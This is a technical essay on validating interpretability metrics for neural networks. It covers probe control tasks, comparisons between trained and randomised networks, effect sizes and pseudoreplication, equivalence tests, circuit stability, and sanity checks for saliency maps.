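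Hewitt and Liang could often fix this by making the probe smaller. When they cut the hidden layer of the part-of-speech probe from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, but its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

They also compared two trained layers of ELMo with an untrained network that received the same word embeddings. The figures below are for linear probes that predict parts of speech, and the control accuracies are calculated from the other two columns.

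| Source of the activations | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Accuracy barely separates the second trained layer from the untrained network. Selectivity separates them by 10.8 points, but 10.5 of those come from the control task. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe that does well there must be using something ELMo learned about grammar. That is plausible, but a layer that only made word identity harder to read, while preserving parts of speech, would also have gained selectivity.

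### What researchers have learned about control tasks since

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues objected that the control task is not a fair match for the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in the real task, but it always has the same label in the control. A lookup table can therefore solve the control for every word it has seen, but it can't fully solve the real task.

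Later results support this objection. On ELMo's embeddings, which contain no context, Voita and Titov's probe scored 93.7 per cent on the real labels and 96.3 per cent on the random ones. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found negative selectivity at every stage of training for two grammatical properties that depend heavily on context, but selectivity rose steadily for both during training. So a selectivity of zero has no special meaning, and changes in selectivity are more informative than its sign.

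Pimentel and colleagues also disagreed with the aim. They argued that if the question is how much information the activations contain, the best probe is the most accurate one, and there is no reason to penalise memorisation. They preferred to keep the real labels and compare the network's vectors with vectors that ignore context. For English, BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech and fixed word vectors left 0.39, so context reduced the uncertainty by 0.16 bits. In theory this gain can't be negative, but the estimate for Turkish was −0.13, which shows how much the estimate depends on how well the probes learn.

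Their argument has an awkward consequence, which they accept. BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence, because in principle one could recover the sentence from them. People who train probes usually want to know how *easily* a property can be read from the activations. Voita and Titov proposed a way to measure that. Suppose Alice knows the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first batch of $t_1$ labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that batch, use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain, and continue. With $K$ possible labels, the total length is

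$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i} \log_2 p_i(\text{batch } i+1 \mid \text{activations}),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $i$ batches. A property that a probe can learn from few examples gives a short message. On ELMo's embeddings, where accuracy favoured the random labels, the real labels took 173 kilobits and the random ones 302. Across ten probe designs, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order eight times and message length never did.

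Li, Cotterell and Sachan found that which probe is best can depend on whether probes are judged by control tasks or by randomised networks. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), they tested two ordinary probes on the language model GPT-2, and a third approach that trains a prefix of vectors to make GPT-2 output the labels itself.

| Probe for parts of speech | Trained GPT-2, real labels | Trained GPT-2, random labels | Randomised GPT-2, real labels |
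|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% |
| Two-layer network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% |

The prefix is the worst of the three by selectivity but easily the best by the drop in accuracy on the randomised network, where its 13.1 per cent is about what always guessing the most common label would give. The researchers traced the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. When they ran the control task on the randomised GPT-2, the prefix's accuracy fell from 74.5 to 7.7 per cent, so it had needed the trained network to memorise the labels. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, and selectivity doesn't measure the probe alone.

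A control must also match the shortcut available to the probe. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, omits control tasks because its test words never appear in the probe's training data, so memorising words doesn't help. This argument seems right, and Wang and colleagues' results show what can happen when a control is used anyway. In some of their tasks, every word combination in the test data was new, so the control probe did worse than guessing the average. Its score was negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

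In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a probe could use position as a shortcut, because success was more common from some points in a chain of reasoning than from others. One control gave each position a fixed random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any link between a label and its individual state. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, for networks trained on small artificial tasks. When the task was to track whether a count was odd or even, the control probes stayed within 0.2 points of 50 per cent and the real ones reached at least 99.97 per cent. Few contrasts are this clear, and the artificial tasks helped.

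Even when two controls have similar average scores, the choice between them can affect whether a result looks unusual, because a score outside the range of one could fall within the wider range of the other. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared a control with random labels and a control with random probe directions, and found that they differed more in spread than in average score.

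### Graded contrasts

Most of the contrasts so far compare extremes, and the PHQ-9 example showed why that is a weak test. A harder test is to score a series of systems whose order is known and check whether the metric ranks them correctly. The series also shows how small a difference the metric can detect. A long series is hard to pass by luck, since an unrelated metric has only a 1 in 120 chance of ranking five systems correctly.

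Checkpoints are the easiest series to obtain because some developers publish them. Wang and colleagues scored 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, from step 1 to step 143,000, on 12 properties of words and sentences. They spaced the checkpoints roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts more of them early in training, when much of the change happens. Selectivity mostly rose through training. The control probes' scores hardly moved, so the rise came from higher scores on the real labels, unlike the difference in selectivity between ELMo's layers.

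A sound metric need not rise throughout training. Wang and colleagues' own metric, Concept Energy, measures how much the training objective is acting on the directions that encode a property, compared with directions from a control probe. For properties such as parts of speech, it mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 and then declined. The objective may act less on these directions once the network has learned the property, so a test that required a steady rise would have wrongly rejected the metric. Comparing the earliest checkpoints with later ones was more useful. In the larger model, 59 per cent of the measurements were positive during the first 32 steps, not far from the 50 per cent expected from noise, against 90 per cent from step 64 onwards.

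Everything changes between checkpoints, including the scale of the weights, so planted structure gives a cleaner series. A researcher can build networks with one, two or three planted parts, or take an oracle and replace a growing share of it with errors. The order of the systems is then certain, and the researcher can make the steps as small as the metric's intended use requires.

### Should the score change at all?

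Before running a test, the researcher has to decide whether the metric should differ between the systems, which depends on what it is meant to measure. For example, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) multiplied the activations $x$ of a 256-unit layer in an image classifier by a random rotation matrix $Q$. If the rest of the network first undoes the rotation, every output stays the same, but each unit's response becomes a mixture of the old responses.

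A metric for how well individual units match recognisable concepts should be able to change under rotation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a later version of the work, reports that rotation significantly reduced the score in both networks tested. This is evidence that the original units were special, which a metric that ignores rotation could not have provided.

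The accuracy of a linear probe should stay the same. If a probe scores the original activations with weights $w$, a probe with weights $Qw$ gives identical scores on the rotated ones, because

$$(Qw)^\top (Qx) = w^\top Q^\top Q x = w^\top x .$$

Every linear probe on the original layer therefore has an exact counterpart on the rotated layer. If the measured accuracy differs between the two layers by more than it varies across repeated training runs, the cause is how the researcher trained or scored the probe.

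This check is useful in practice because networks can also differ by a rotation that nobody applied. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) trained an SAE on one small transformer and applied it to others trained from different random seeds. The SAE reconstructed their activations worse than it reconstructed random noise with a matching mean and covariance. Aligning each pair of networks with a single rotation raised explained variance to between 0.976 and 0.990. Most of the original gap came from a difference in orientation, so it would have been a mistake to read it as a difference in what the networks had learned. The higher score doesn't prove that the networks learned the same features, though, because the matched noise scored 0.94 to 0.98.

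## Deciding whether the scores separate the groups

Scoring the systems on both sides of a contrast produces two lists of numbers, which usually overlap. In an invented example, ten trained networks average 0.88 on some metric and ten randomised networks average 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.03 within each group. The metric puts the groups in the right order, but a researcher still has to work out how well it separates them and whether the gap could be due to chance.

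### The size of the difference

Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the two means in units of the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{s} = \frac{0.88 - 0.84}{0.03} \approx 1.33,$$

where $s$ pools the standard deviations of the two groups. Psychologists often call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that these labels are arbitrary.

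The area under the ROC curve is easier to interpret. To draw the curve, a researcher slides a cut-off from the highest score to the lowest and plots the share of trained networks above it against the share of randomised ones. As with the PHQ-9, the area is a probability, here the chance that a trained network picked at random outscores a randomised one picked at random. Dowding and Haufe (2017) explain in *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* that the area is equivalent to the Mann-Whitney statistic, so a researcher can find it by comparing every trained network with every randomised one (100 pairs here) and calculating the share of pairs in which the trained one scores higher. An area below 0.5 means the randomised networks tend to score higher, which is a failure if the researcher predicted the opposite.

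If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the area depends only on the means and standard deviations:

$$\text{area} = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_t - m_r}{\sqrt{s_t^2 + s_r^2}}.$$

Here $m_t$ and $s_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the trained networks' scores, $m_r$ and $s_r$ are those of the randomised networks' scores, and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) proves the formula by noting that the difference between one random score from each group is normal, and that the area is the chance that this difference is positive. With equal standard deviations the formula becomes $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, which is about 0.83 in the example. Counting pairs is safer when the scores are skewed, as they may be for a metric that cannot exceed 1. In simulations in *Not normal*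 (Perugini, Calignano and Pastore, 2026), the probability converted from $d$ was biased when the means differed, even though the estimates of $d$ were good.

An area of 0.83 is not much help in classifying a single new network. The best cut-off is 0.86, halfway between the means, and it misclassifies about a quarter of each group. A score of 0.87 is only about 1.6 times as likely from a trained network as from a randomised one, so if the two kinds were equally common, a network with that score would have a 61 per cent chance of being trained. People don't need a metric to find out whether a network is trained, but they do use these scores to judge individual explanations, where overlap also limits their usefulness.

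Psychiatry has the same problem. Loth, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) note in *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery* that a common minimum for diagnosis is to classify 80 per cent of both cases and controls correctly, which requires a $d$ of about 1.66. The largest effects they found in autism research were about 1.1. Over 95 per cent of the studies they examined did not include the words "on average" in their abstracts.

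With ten networks per group, the estimate of the area is also uncertain. The variance formula in Dowding and Haufe gives a standard error of about 0.10, so the true area could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.64 to nearly 1.

### Counting networks instead of latents

Many comparisons involve only one trained and one randomised network, with many latents from each. In another invented example, 1,000 latents from the trained network average 0.72 and 1,000 from the randomised one average 0.70, both with a standard deviation of 0.15. Then $d$ is 0.13 and the area is 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A t test still gives a p-value of 0.003, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise only three times in a thousand if there were no real difference.

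For two groups of $n$ scores, the test statistic is $t = d\sqrt{n/2}$. It is 2.98 here, the same as for the ten trained and ten randomised networks, because $d$ is one tenth the size but there are a hundred times as many scores. *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* likewise notes that a larger sample of brain scans can make even a very small difference significant without reducing the overlap between the groups.

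The p-value also assumes that the 2,000 scores are independent, but they are not. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity to which a researcher can independently assign a treatment. Here the treatment is training or randomisation, which applies to a whole network. Each group therefore contains only one experimental unit, no matter how many latents are scored. Two networks trained from different random seeds might also differ by 0.02, and this cannot be checked with one network per group.

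Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, and it is common. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) surveyed experiments in which researchers treated parent animals and measured their offspring, in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* Only 22 per cent replicated the right unit, 46 per cent had pseudoreplication, and the rest gave too little information to judge. *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* describes a closer parallel, in which researchers measure many cells from a few people and treat every cell as independent.

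A simple formula shows why extra latents do not help. If a group has $k$ networks with $m$ latents each, the standard error of its average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between networks and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between latents within a network. Adding latents shrinks only the second term. With $\sigma_b = 0.03$ and $\sigma_w = 0.15$, 1,000 latents from one network give a standard error of about 0.030, while 100 latents from each of ten networks give 0.011. The number of latents to score is the same, but the second design is nearly three times as precise.

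With several networks per group, the simplest sound analysis is to average the latents' scores within each network and compare those averages between groups. Dowding and Haufe show that weighting each average by its precision detects more real differences, though the gain should be small if every network has the same number of latents and their scores vary equally. Retraining an SAE from a new seed also changes its scores, so a careful study repeats the SAE training with different seeds.

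A random sample of latents is enough to support a claim about two particular networks and their dictionaries, but not a claim about what training does.

### Ranking the real network among randomised copies

Training ten language models is expensive, but randomising one ten times is cheap. The Monte Carlo test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes advantage of this. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and records a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then makes $B$ randomised copies and repeats everything on each, including training a new probe. The p-value comes from the rank of the real score among the others:

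$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{copies scoring at least } T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If the trained network were another draw from the randomised family, its score would be equally likely to have any of the $B+1$ ranks, so it would rank first with probability $1/(B+1)$. This is the smallest p-value the test can give. It is about 0.048 for $B = 20$, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.0099 for $B = 100$. The test does not assume normally distributed scores, and its false-alarm rate is correct for any $B$.

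The 1 in the numerator keeps the p-value from being zero when a score beats every copy. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give an example from genetics with 30,000 genes and 1,000 random permutations for each. Without the 1, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them.

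*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to three sets of linear probes, with 100 randomised copies each time.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable (BERT) | Every layer is well above random guessing | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Large effects over always guessing the commonest label | Only the middle layers are significantly better, and the effects are much smaller |
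| Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia, embeddings kept) | Embeddings are about 100 standard deviations above guessing | The final layers are about 25 standard deviations better |

The choice of baseline changes the conclusion most for film reviews. Every layer of BERT appears to represent sentiment when compared with guessing, but none beat 96 or more of the 100 randomised copies, which was the threshold for significance.

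The gap of 25 standard deviations for the place names is large relative to the spread among randomised copies, but that spread is small, and the paper describes the trained layers' improvement as slight. A p-value doesn't show the size of the improvement either, because a network that beats all 100 copies by any margin gets 0.0099. Reports should therefore always give the raw scores beside the p-value.

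A researcher can also keep the network and randomise the explanation. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing a published circuit damaged the behaviour more than removing random circuits of the same size, using 100 random circuits from the same network. All four circuits found in trained models passed when the random circuits came only from parts of the network outside the published one. One of the four failed when they could come from anywhere in the network. The first test is easier to pass because its random circuits exclude every connection that the original researchers thought important.

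### When the difference is not significant

The film-review result does not establish that BERT's activations are no more informative about sentiment than random ones. BERT's advantage over the randomised copies grew in the later layers, which may be a real difference that the experiment was too imprecise to confirm. Similarly, if a metric gives trained and randomised networks similar scores, that is weak evidence against the metric when the study would probably have missed a real difference.

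A study's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. With ten networks per group, a t test has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a $d$ of 1.33, but less than a 20 per cent chance of detecting a $d$ of 0.5. Failing to detect a difference with so few networks therefore does not show that the metric is useless.

To show that a metric fails, the researcher needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The first step is to choose a margin $\Delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. The researcher then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the true difference is at least $\Delta$ and that it is at most $-\Delta$. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the two statistics:

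$$t_L = \frac{(\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0) + \Delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{(\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0) - \Delta}{\text{SE}},$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. If $t_L$ is high enough and $t_U$ low enough, the difference is too small to matter in either direction. At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

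Suppose a second invented metric averages 0.85 on ten trained networks and 0.84 on ten randomised ones, again with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the margin is 0.02. The difference is not significant ($p = 0.47$), but the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.013 to 0.033. The result is inconclusive because the interval extends past the margin, so the study has not ruled out a difference that matters. With 100 networks per group and the same averages, the interval would run from 0.003 to 0.017, which is within the margin. The metric would have failed, even though the difference would be statistically significant ($p = 0.02$). Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) discuss this last outcome, a real difference that is too small to matter, in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*.

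In a known-groups test, researchers predict which group should score higher, so they can drop one of the two hypotheses. They only need to show that the trained networks' advantage is smaller than $\Delta$.

Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the interval, because afterward they could pick one just outside it. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of difference would change a decision. For an interpretability metric, that might be the gain that papers present as progress. If papers present a 0.02 improvement between two methods as progress, but trained and untrained systems differ by less than 0.02 on the metric, then the metric has failed as a way to compare those methods.

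For fields with no such guide, Lakens suggests falling back on the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. This margin seems too wide for testing metrics. With ten networks per group, it would be about 1.3 standard deviations, so a researcher could dismiss a metric that separated the groups about as well as the one in the first example.

Ruling out smaller differences takes many networks. The sample sizes below come from Lakens and give an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence if the true difference is zero. The areas are calculated for normally distributed scores.

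| Margin ($d$) | Equivalent area under the curve | Networks needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 429 |

Training this many networks is feasible when they are small, but not when they are large language models. Pairing each trained network with its own starting weights reduces the number needed, but only if the scores within a pair tend to rise and fall together. A researcher studying a large model may have to limit the claim to that one model.

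Shi and colleagues' own "equivalence" test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the circuit and the full network are about equally likely to outperform each other, and the circuit passes unless the data contradict this. A circuit could therefore pass because the researcher tried too few examples. The four circuits from trained models all failed anyway. One of them passed a different test, which checks whether removing a circuit leaves the rest of the network's performance unrelated to the original's. This result is more doubtful, because it depends on the data not showing a relationship, and Shi and colleagues say that they did not study how often their test would miss one.

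### Many layers and many metrics

A researcher who tests five metrics on each of 12 layers runs 60 tests. At a threshold of 0.05, about three should be significant even if no metric can separate the groups. The dead salmon result also came from running many tests without correction. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and gives about 0.0008 here. The Monte Carlo test needs at least 1,199 randomised copies to produce a p-value that small. Even with one metric and 12 layers it needs 239, so no layer could have passed the corrected threshold with the 100 copies used in the BERT experiments.

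A researcher who plans to report the best layer can use fewer randomised copies by also picking each copy's own best layer and comparing the best scores. This is a single test, so 20 copies are enough again. It also accounts for the similarity of results from neighbouring layers, which Bonferroni ignores.

No correction for multiple tests is needed if the claim requires every test to succeed, for example that a metric separates the groups at all 12 layers, because extra tests then make a false success less likely. The correction is for claims that one success out of many would support.

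### How much circuit scores vary

All of these calculations need an estimate of how much a score varies, and papers on circuits seldom give one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation for a popular family of methods that estimate how much each connection in a network matters and keep the most important ones. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard language tasks. For each combination, they bootstrapped 100 datasets, drawing from the original examples with replacement, and searched for the circuit again with each one.

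The Jaccard index measures the similarity of two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Averaged over models and tasks, it was 0.56 for bootstrap resamples, 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for reworded prompts. The bootstrap figure may somewhat understate the similarity, because a resampled dataset repeats some examples and omits about a third of the originals.

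Much of the instability starts with individual connections, whose effects vary between inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was about half the mean. With a fast approximation that researchers often use instead, it was often larger than the mean. Estimating a connection's average effect with a standard error of 10 per cent therefore takes about 25 inputs with the exact method and often more than 100 with the approximation.

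Méloux and colleagues also report circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's. On the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence, it averaged 0.66 in the base Llama model, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across resamples. If another network's circuit error varied as much, the difference between the two would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so resampling alone could easily produce a gap of 0.05 in a known-groups test. Bootstrapping the inputs measures only the variation due to the choice of inputs, not how much the score would change if someone trained the network again.

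Very different explanations can also get nearly the same score. On a task about comparing years, the researchers tried seven settings of the method on the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six of the resulting circuits had a circuit error of 0.19 or 0.20, although they ranged from 10 to 28 connections, and one had a Jaccard index of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement meets that standard. Its average is 1.00, and the circuit the method found has a single connection.

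## Saliency maps on trained and randomised networks

The best-known comparison of trained and randomised networks in interpretability uses saliency maps of image classifiers. A classifier trained to recognise birds should arrive at its output differently from one with random weights, so a saliency method should produce different maps for the two from the same photograph. A workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that the maps were surprisingly similar. Later that year, a fuller paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), limited this criticism to certain methods and introduced two tests that researchers still use.

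These tests evaluate saliency methods rather than metrics, but each needs a metric for how similar two maps are. Much of the debate since 2018 has been about these similarity metrics.

### The two tests

In the first test, the researcher replaces a network's weights with random values and compares the saliency maps from before and after. Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, in 17 stages, starting at the output and continuing until every weight was random. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the rest unchanged.

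For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it classified over 95 per cent of those images correctly. It could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. Suppose a method produces maps to explain diagnoses made from CT scans, and the maps stay the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses. Then the maps can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

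Most of the methods they tested are variants of the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on the way back from the output to the pixels, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients does something similar:

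$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $F$ is the network's score for the class and $x'$ is a reference image, often plain black. The integral averages the gradient over a series of images that change gradually from $x'$ to $x$.

| Method | Maps after randomising the weights | Maps after training on shuffled labels |
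|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| GradCAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed, but still highlighted plausible parts of the image |
| Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients | Looked similar, but the signs changed | Signs changed, but the object's shape stayed visible |

One network was trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided backpropagation gave nearly indistinguishable maps for this network and for a copy whose weights were all random.

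Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps to the output of an edge detector, which depends only on the image. They also showed how edges can appear in a saliency map without any training. In a network with a single convolutional layer, a pixel's gradient depends on which nearby units are active. Across a uniform patch of the image, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant there and changes only where the image changes.

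### Signs and blank pixels

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that the workshop paper's result for integrated gradients arose because the analysis ignored the signs of the values and included pixels that have to be zero in every map.

Their example was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which nearly 80 per cent of a typical image is black. With a black reference image, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a value of zero, whatever the network. These shared zeros are enough to make two maps look alike. If a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining values are positive and unrelated, the expected rank correlation is

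$$\frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2},$$

which is 0.98 for $p = 0.8$.

Leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation between trained and randomised networks only to about 0.4. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness, so bright pixels tend to rank high in both maps even if the gradients are noise. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same images by two sets of random values and got an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs in the saliency maps, the correlation between the trained and fully randomised networks fell to zero.

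In their fuller paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported correlations both with and without signs, and found that the signed ones fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. They still thought the pictures were misleading, because a viewer could make out the bird after several stages of randomisation. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that people use the pictures rather than the numbers. Integrated gradients therefore passes a test of whether its values depend on the weights, but it may fail a test of whether a viewer would notice that the weights had changed.

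Adebayo and colleagues tried to calibrate their measures by comparing real maps with random noise, and the average similarities were all within 0.005 of zero. Integrated gradients maps should instead be compared with the image multiplied by noise, and their similarity to it is well above zero when signs are ignored.

There is also no agreed cut-off for a pass. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) re-initialised only a network's last layer and found rank correlations of 0.30 for plain gradients, 0.30 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for its own method, which it counted as passing. A correlation of 0.30 is hard to interpret because two explanations of the *same* prediction may not correlate strongly either. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a study of six methods in which the median correlation between such pairs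 was below 0.5. The result also depends on the measure used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* found that maps from before and after randomisation were more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation.

### Tasks on which the maps should look alike

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task could make the maps for trained and random networks similar even if the method were sound. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network uses the digit and a random network may respond mostly to it as well. Correct maps for the two networks would then look much the same. ImageNet, which was used for Inception v3, has a milder version of the problem because its photographs often show a single centred object.

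In causal terms the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher compares. Yona and Greenfeld therefore proposed averaging over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]\Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random network. The original test corresponds to using only natural tasks.

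They then designed tasks for which they knew what the map should show. In one, each image was a pair of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the one that belonged to a particular group of five classes. If espresso was in the group, the baboon was irrelevant. In the examples they show, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for the random one.

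This is good evidence that guided backpropagation depends on the network. But the evidence consists of example maps rather than scores, and it doesn't show that the method is informative about ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues saw hardly any change. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful method must depend on the model, but they worry that the test, done carefully, is too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested passed.

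### Noisy maps and the order of randomisation

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation does worse than gradient methods on tests that randomise the network's weights. But when Binder and colleagues covered the highest-ranked parts of an image with blurred patches, the network's score for the class fell faster when they followed guided backpropagation's ranking than when they followed the gradient methods' rankings.

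Part of their explanation is that the randomisation test rewards noise. A common measure of map similarity is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches $A$ and $B$ from the same place in two maps. It multiplies a factor for how close the patches' average values are by a factor for how well their details match. The second factor is

$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A,B) + c}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B) + c},$$

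where cov is the covariance of the two patches, var is the variance of each, and $c$ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and this factor is small. A "method" that ignored the network and drew fresh noise for every map would therefore pass with a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, so they may owe some of their success to this.

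Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reduced the noise in each map by averaging it over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image. This made gradient maps from the trained and randomised networks more similar, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another. The noise that averaging removes seems to explain about a tenth of the gap.

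The other part of Binder and colleagues' explanation is the order of randomisation. If a network's lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't either, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues' theorem covers two equally large groups of activations with random weights, one group at least ten times as strong as the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it at most about 3 per cent of the time. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Randomising one layer of such a network left its output scores clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

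Randomising from the input upwards, or all at once, avoids most of this. The order can matter a lot. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) compared three ways of randomising four layers. Randomising one layer on its own left a rank correlation of 0.92, while the other eleven comparisons gave values between −0.18 and 0.30. But the order can't explain the bone X-ray result, because every weight in that copy was random.

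Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomisation affects the maps, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised tests

Hedström and colleagues also proposed a version that does not compare maps directly. It measures the entropy $H$ of each map, meaning how evenly its values are spread over a set of bins, and calculates the relative rise when all the weights are random:

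$$\frac{H_{\text{random}} - H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{trained}}}.$$

The reasoning is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map should become more disordered. This version reversed one of the original findings by ranking guided backpropagation above plain gradients. The researchers included randomly generated maps as a negative control. The new version ranked these maps lower than the original test did, but in some settings they still ranked slightly above GradCAM or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

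They then measured how reliable each version of the test was. A reliable test should give similar results after slight changes to the images or weights and different results after disruptive ones. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, the original test averaged 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, the averaging version 0.62 and the entropy version 0.65. These gains are small, and no version comes close to 1.

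Every method they tried, including guided backpropagation, produced at least somewhat different maps after randomisation. If the test gives only a yes or no answer, as Binder and colleagues recommend, all the methods pass.

### Changing pixels instead of weights

The evidence for guided backpropagation came from covering parts of an image, and such tests have a similar weakness. Deletion and insertion, the usual metrics for saliency maps, fill in the missing pixels with substitute values called the baseline. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 saliency methods with 11 baselines, including black pixels, random noise and local averages. They found that the methods' ranking by deletion depended heavily on the baseline.

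This happens even in a linear model. Suppose the output is $2x_1 + 5x_2$ and the two pixels have values 3 and 1. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output by 6, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5. Adding the same amount of noise to either pixel moves the output 2.5 times as far for the second. Gradient-times-input ranks the first pixel higher, as deletion does, while the plain gradient ranks the second higher, as noise does. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models gradient-times-input is optimal under deletion with a zero baseline, and the plain gradient is optimal with uniform noise.

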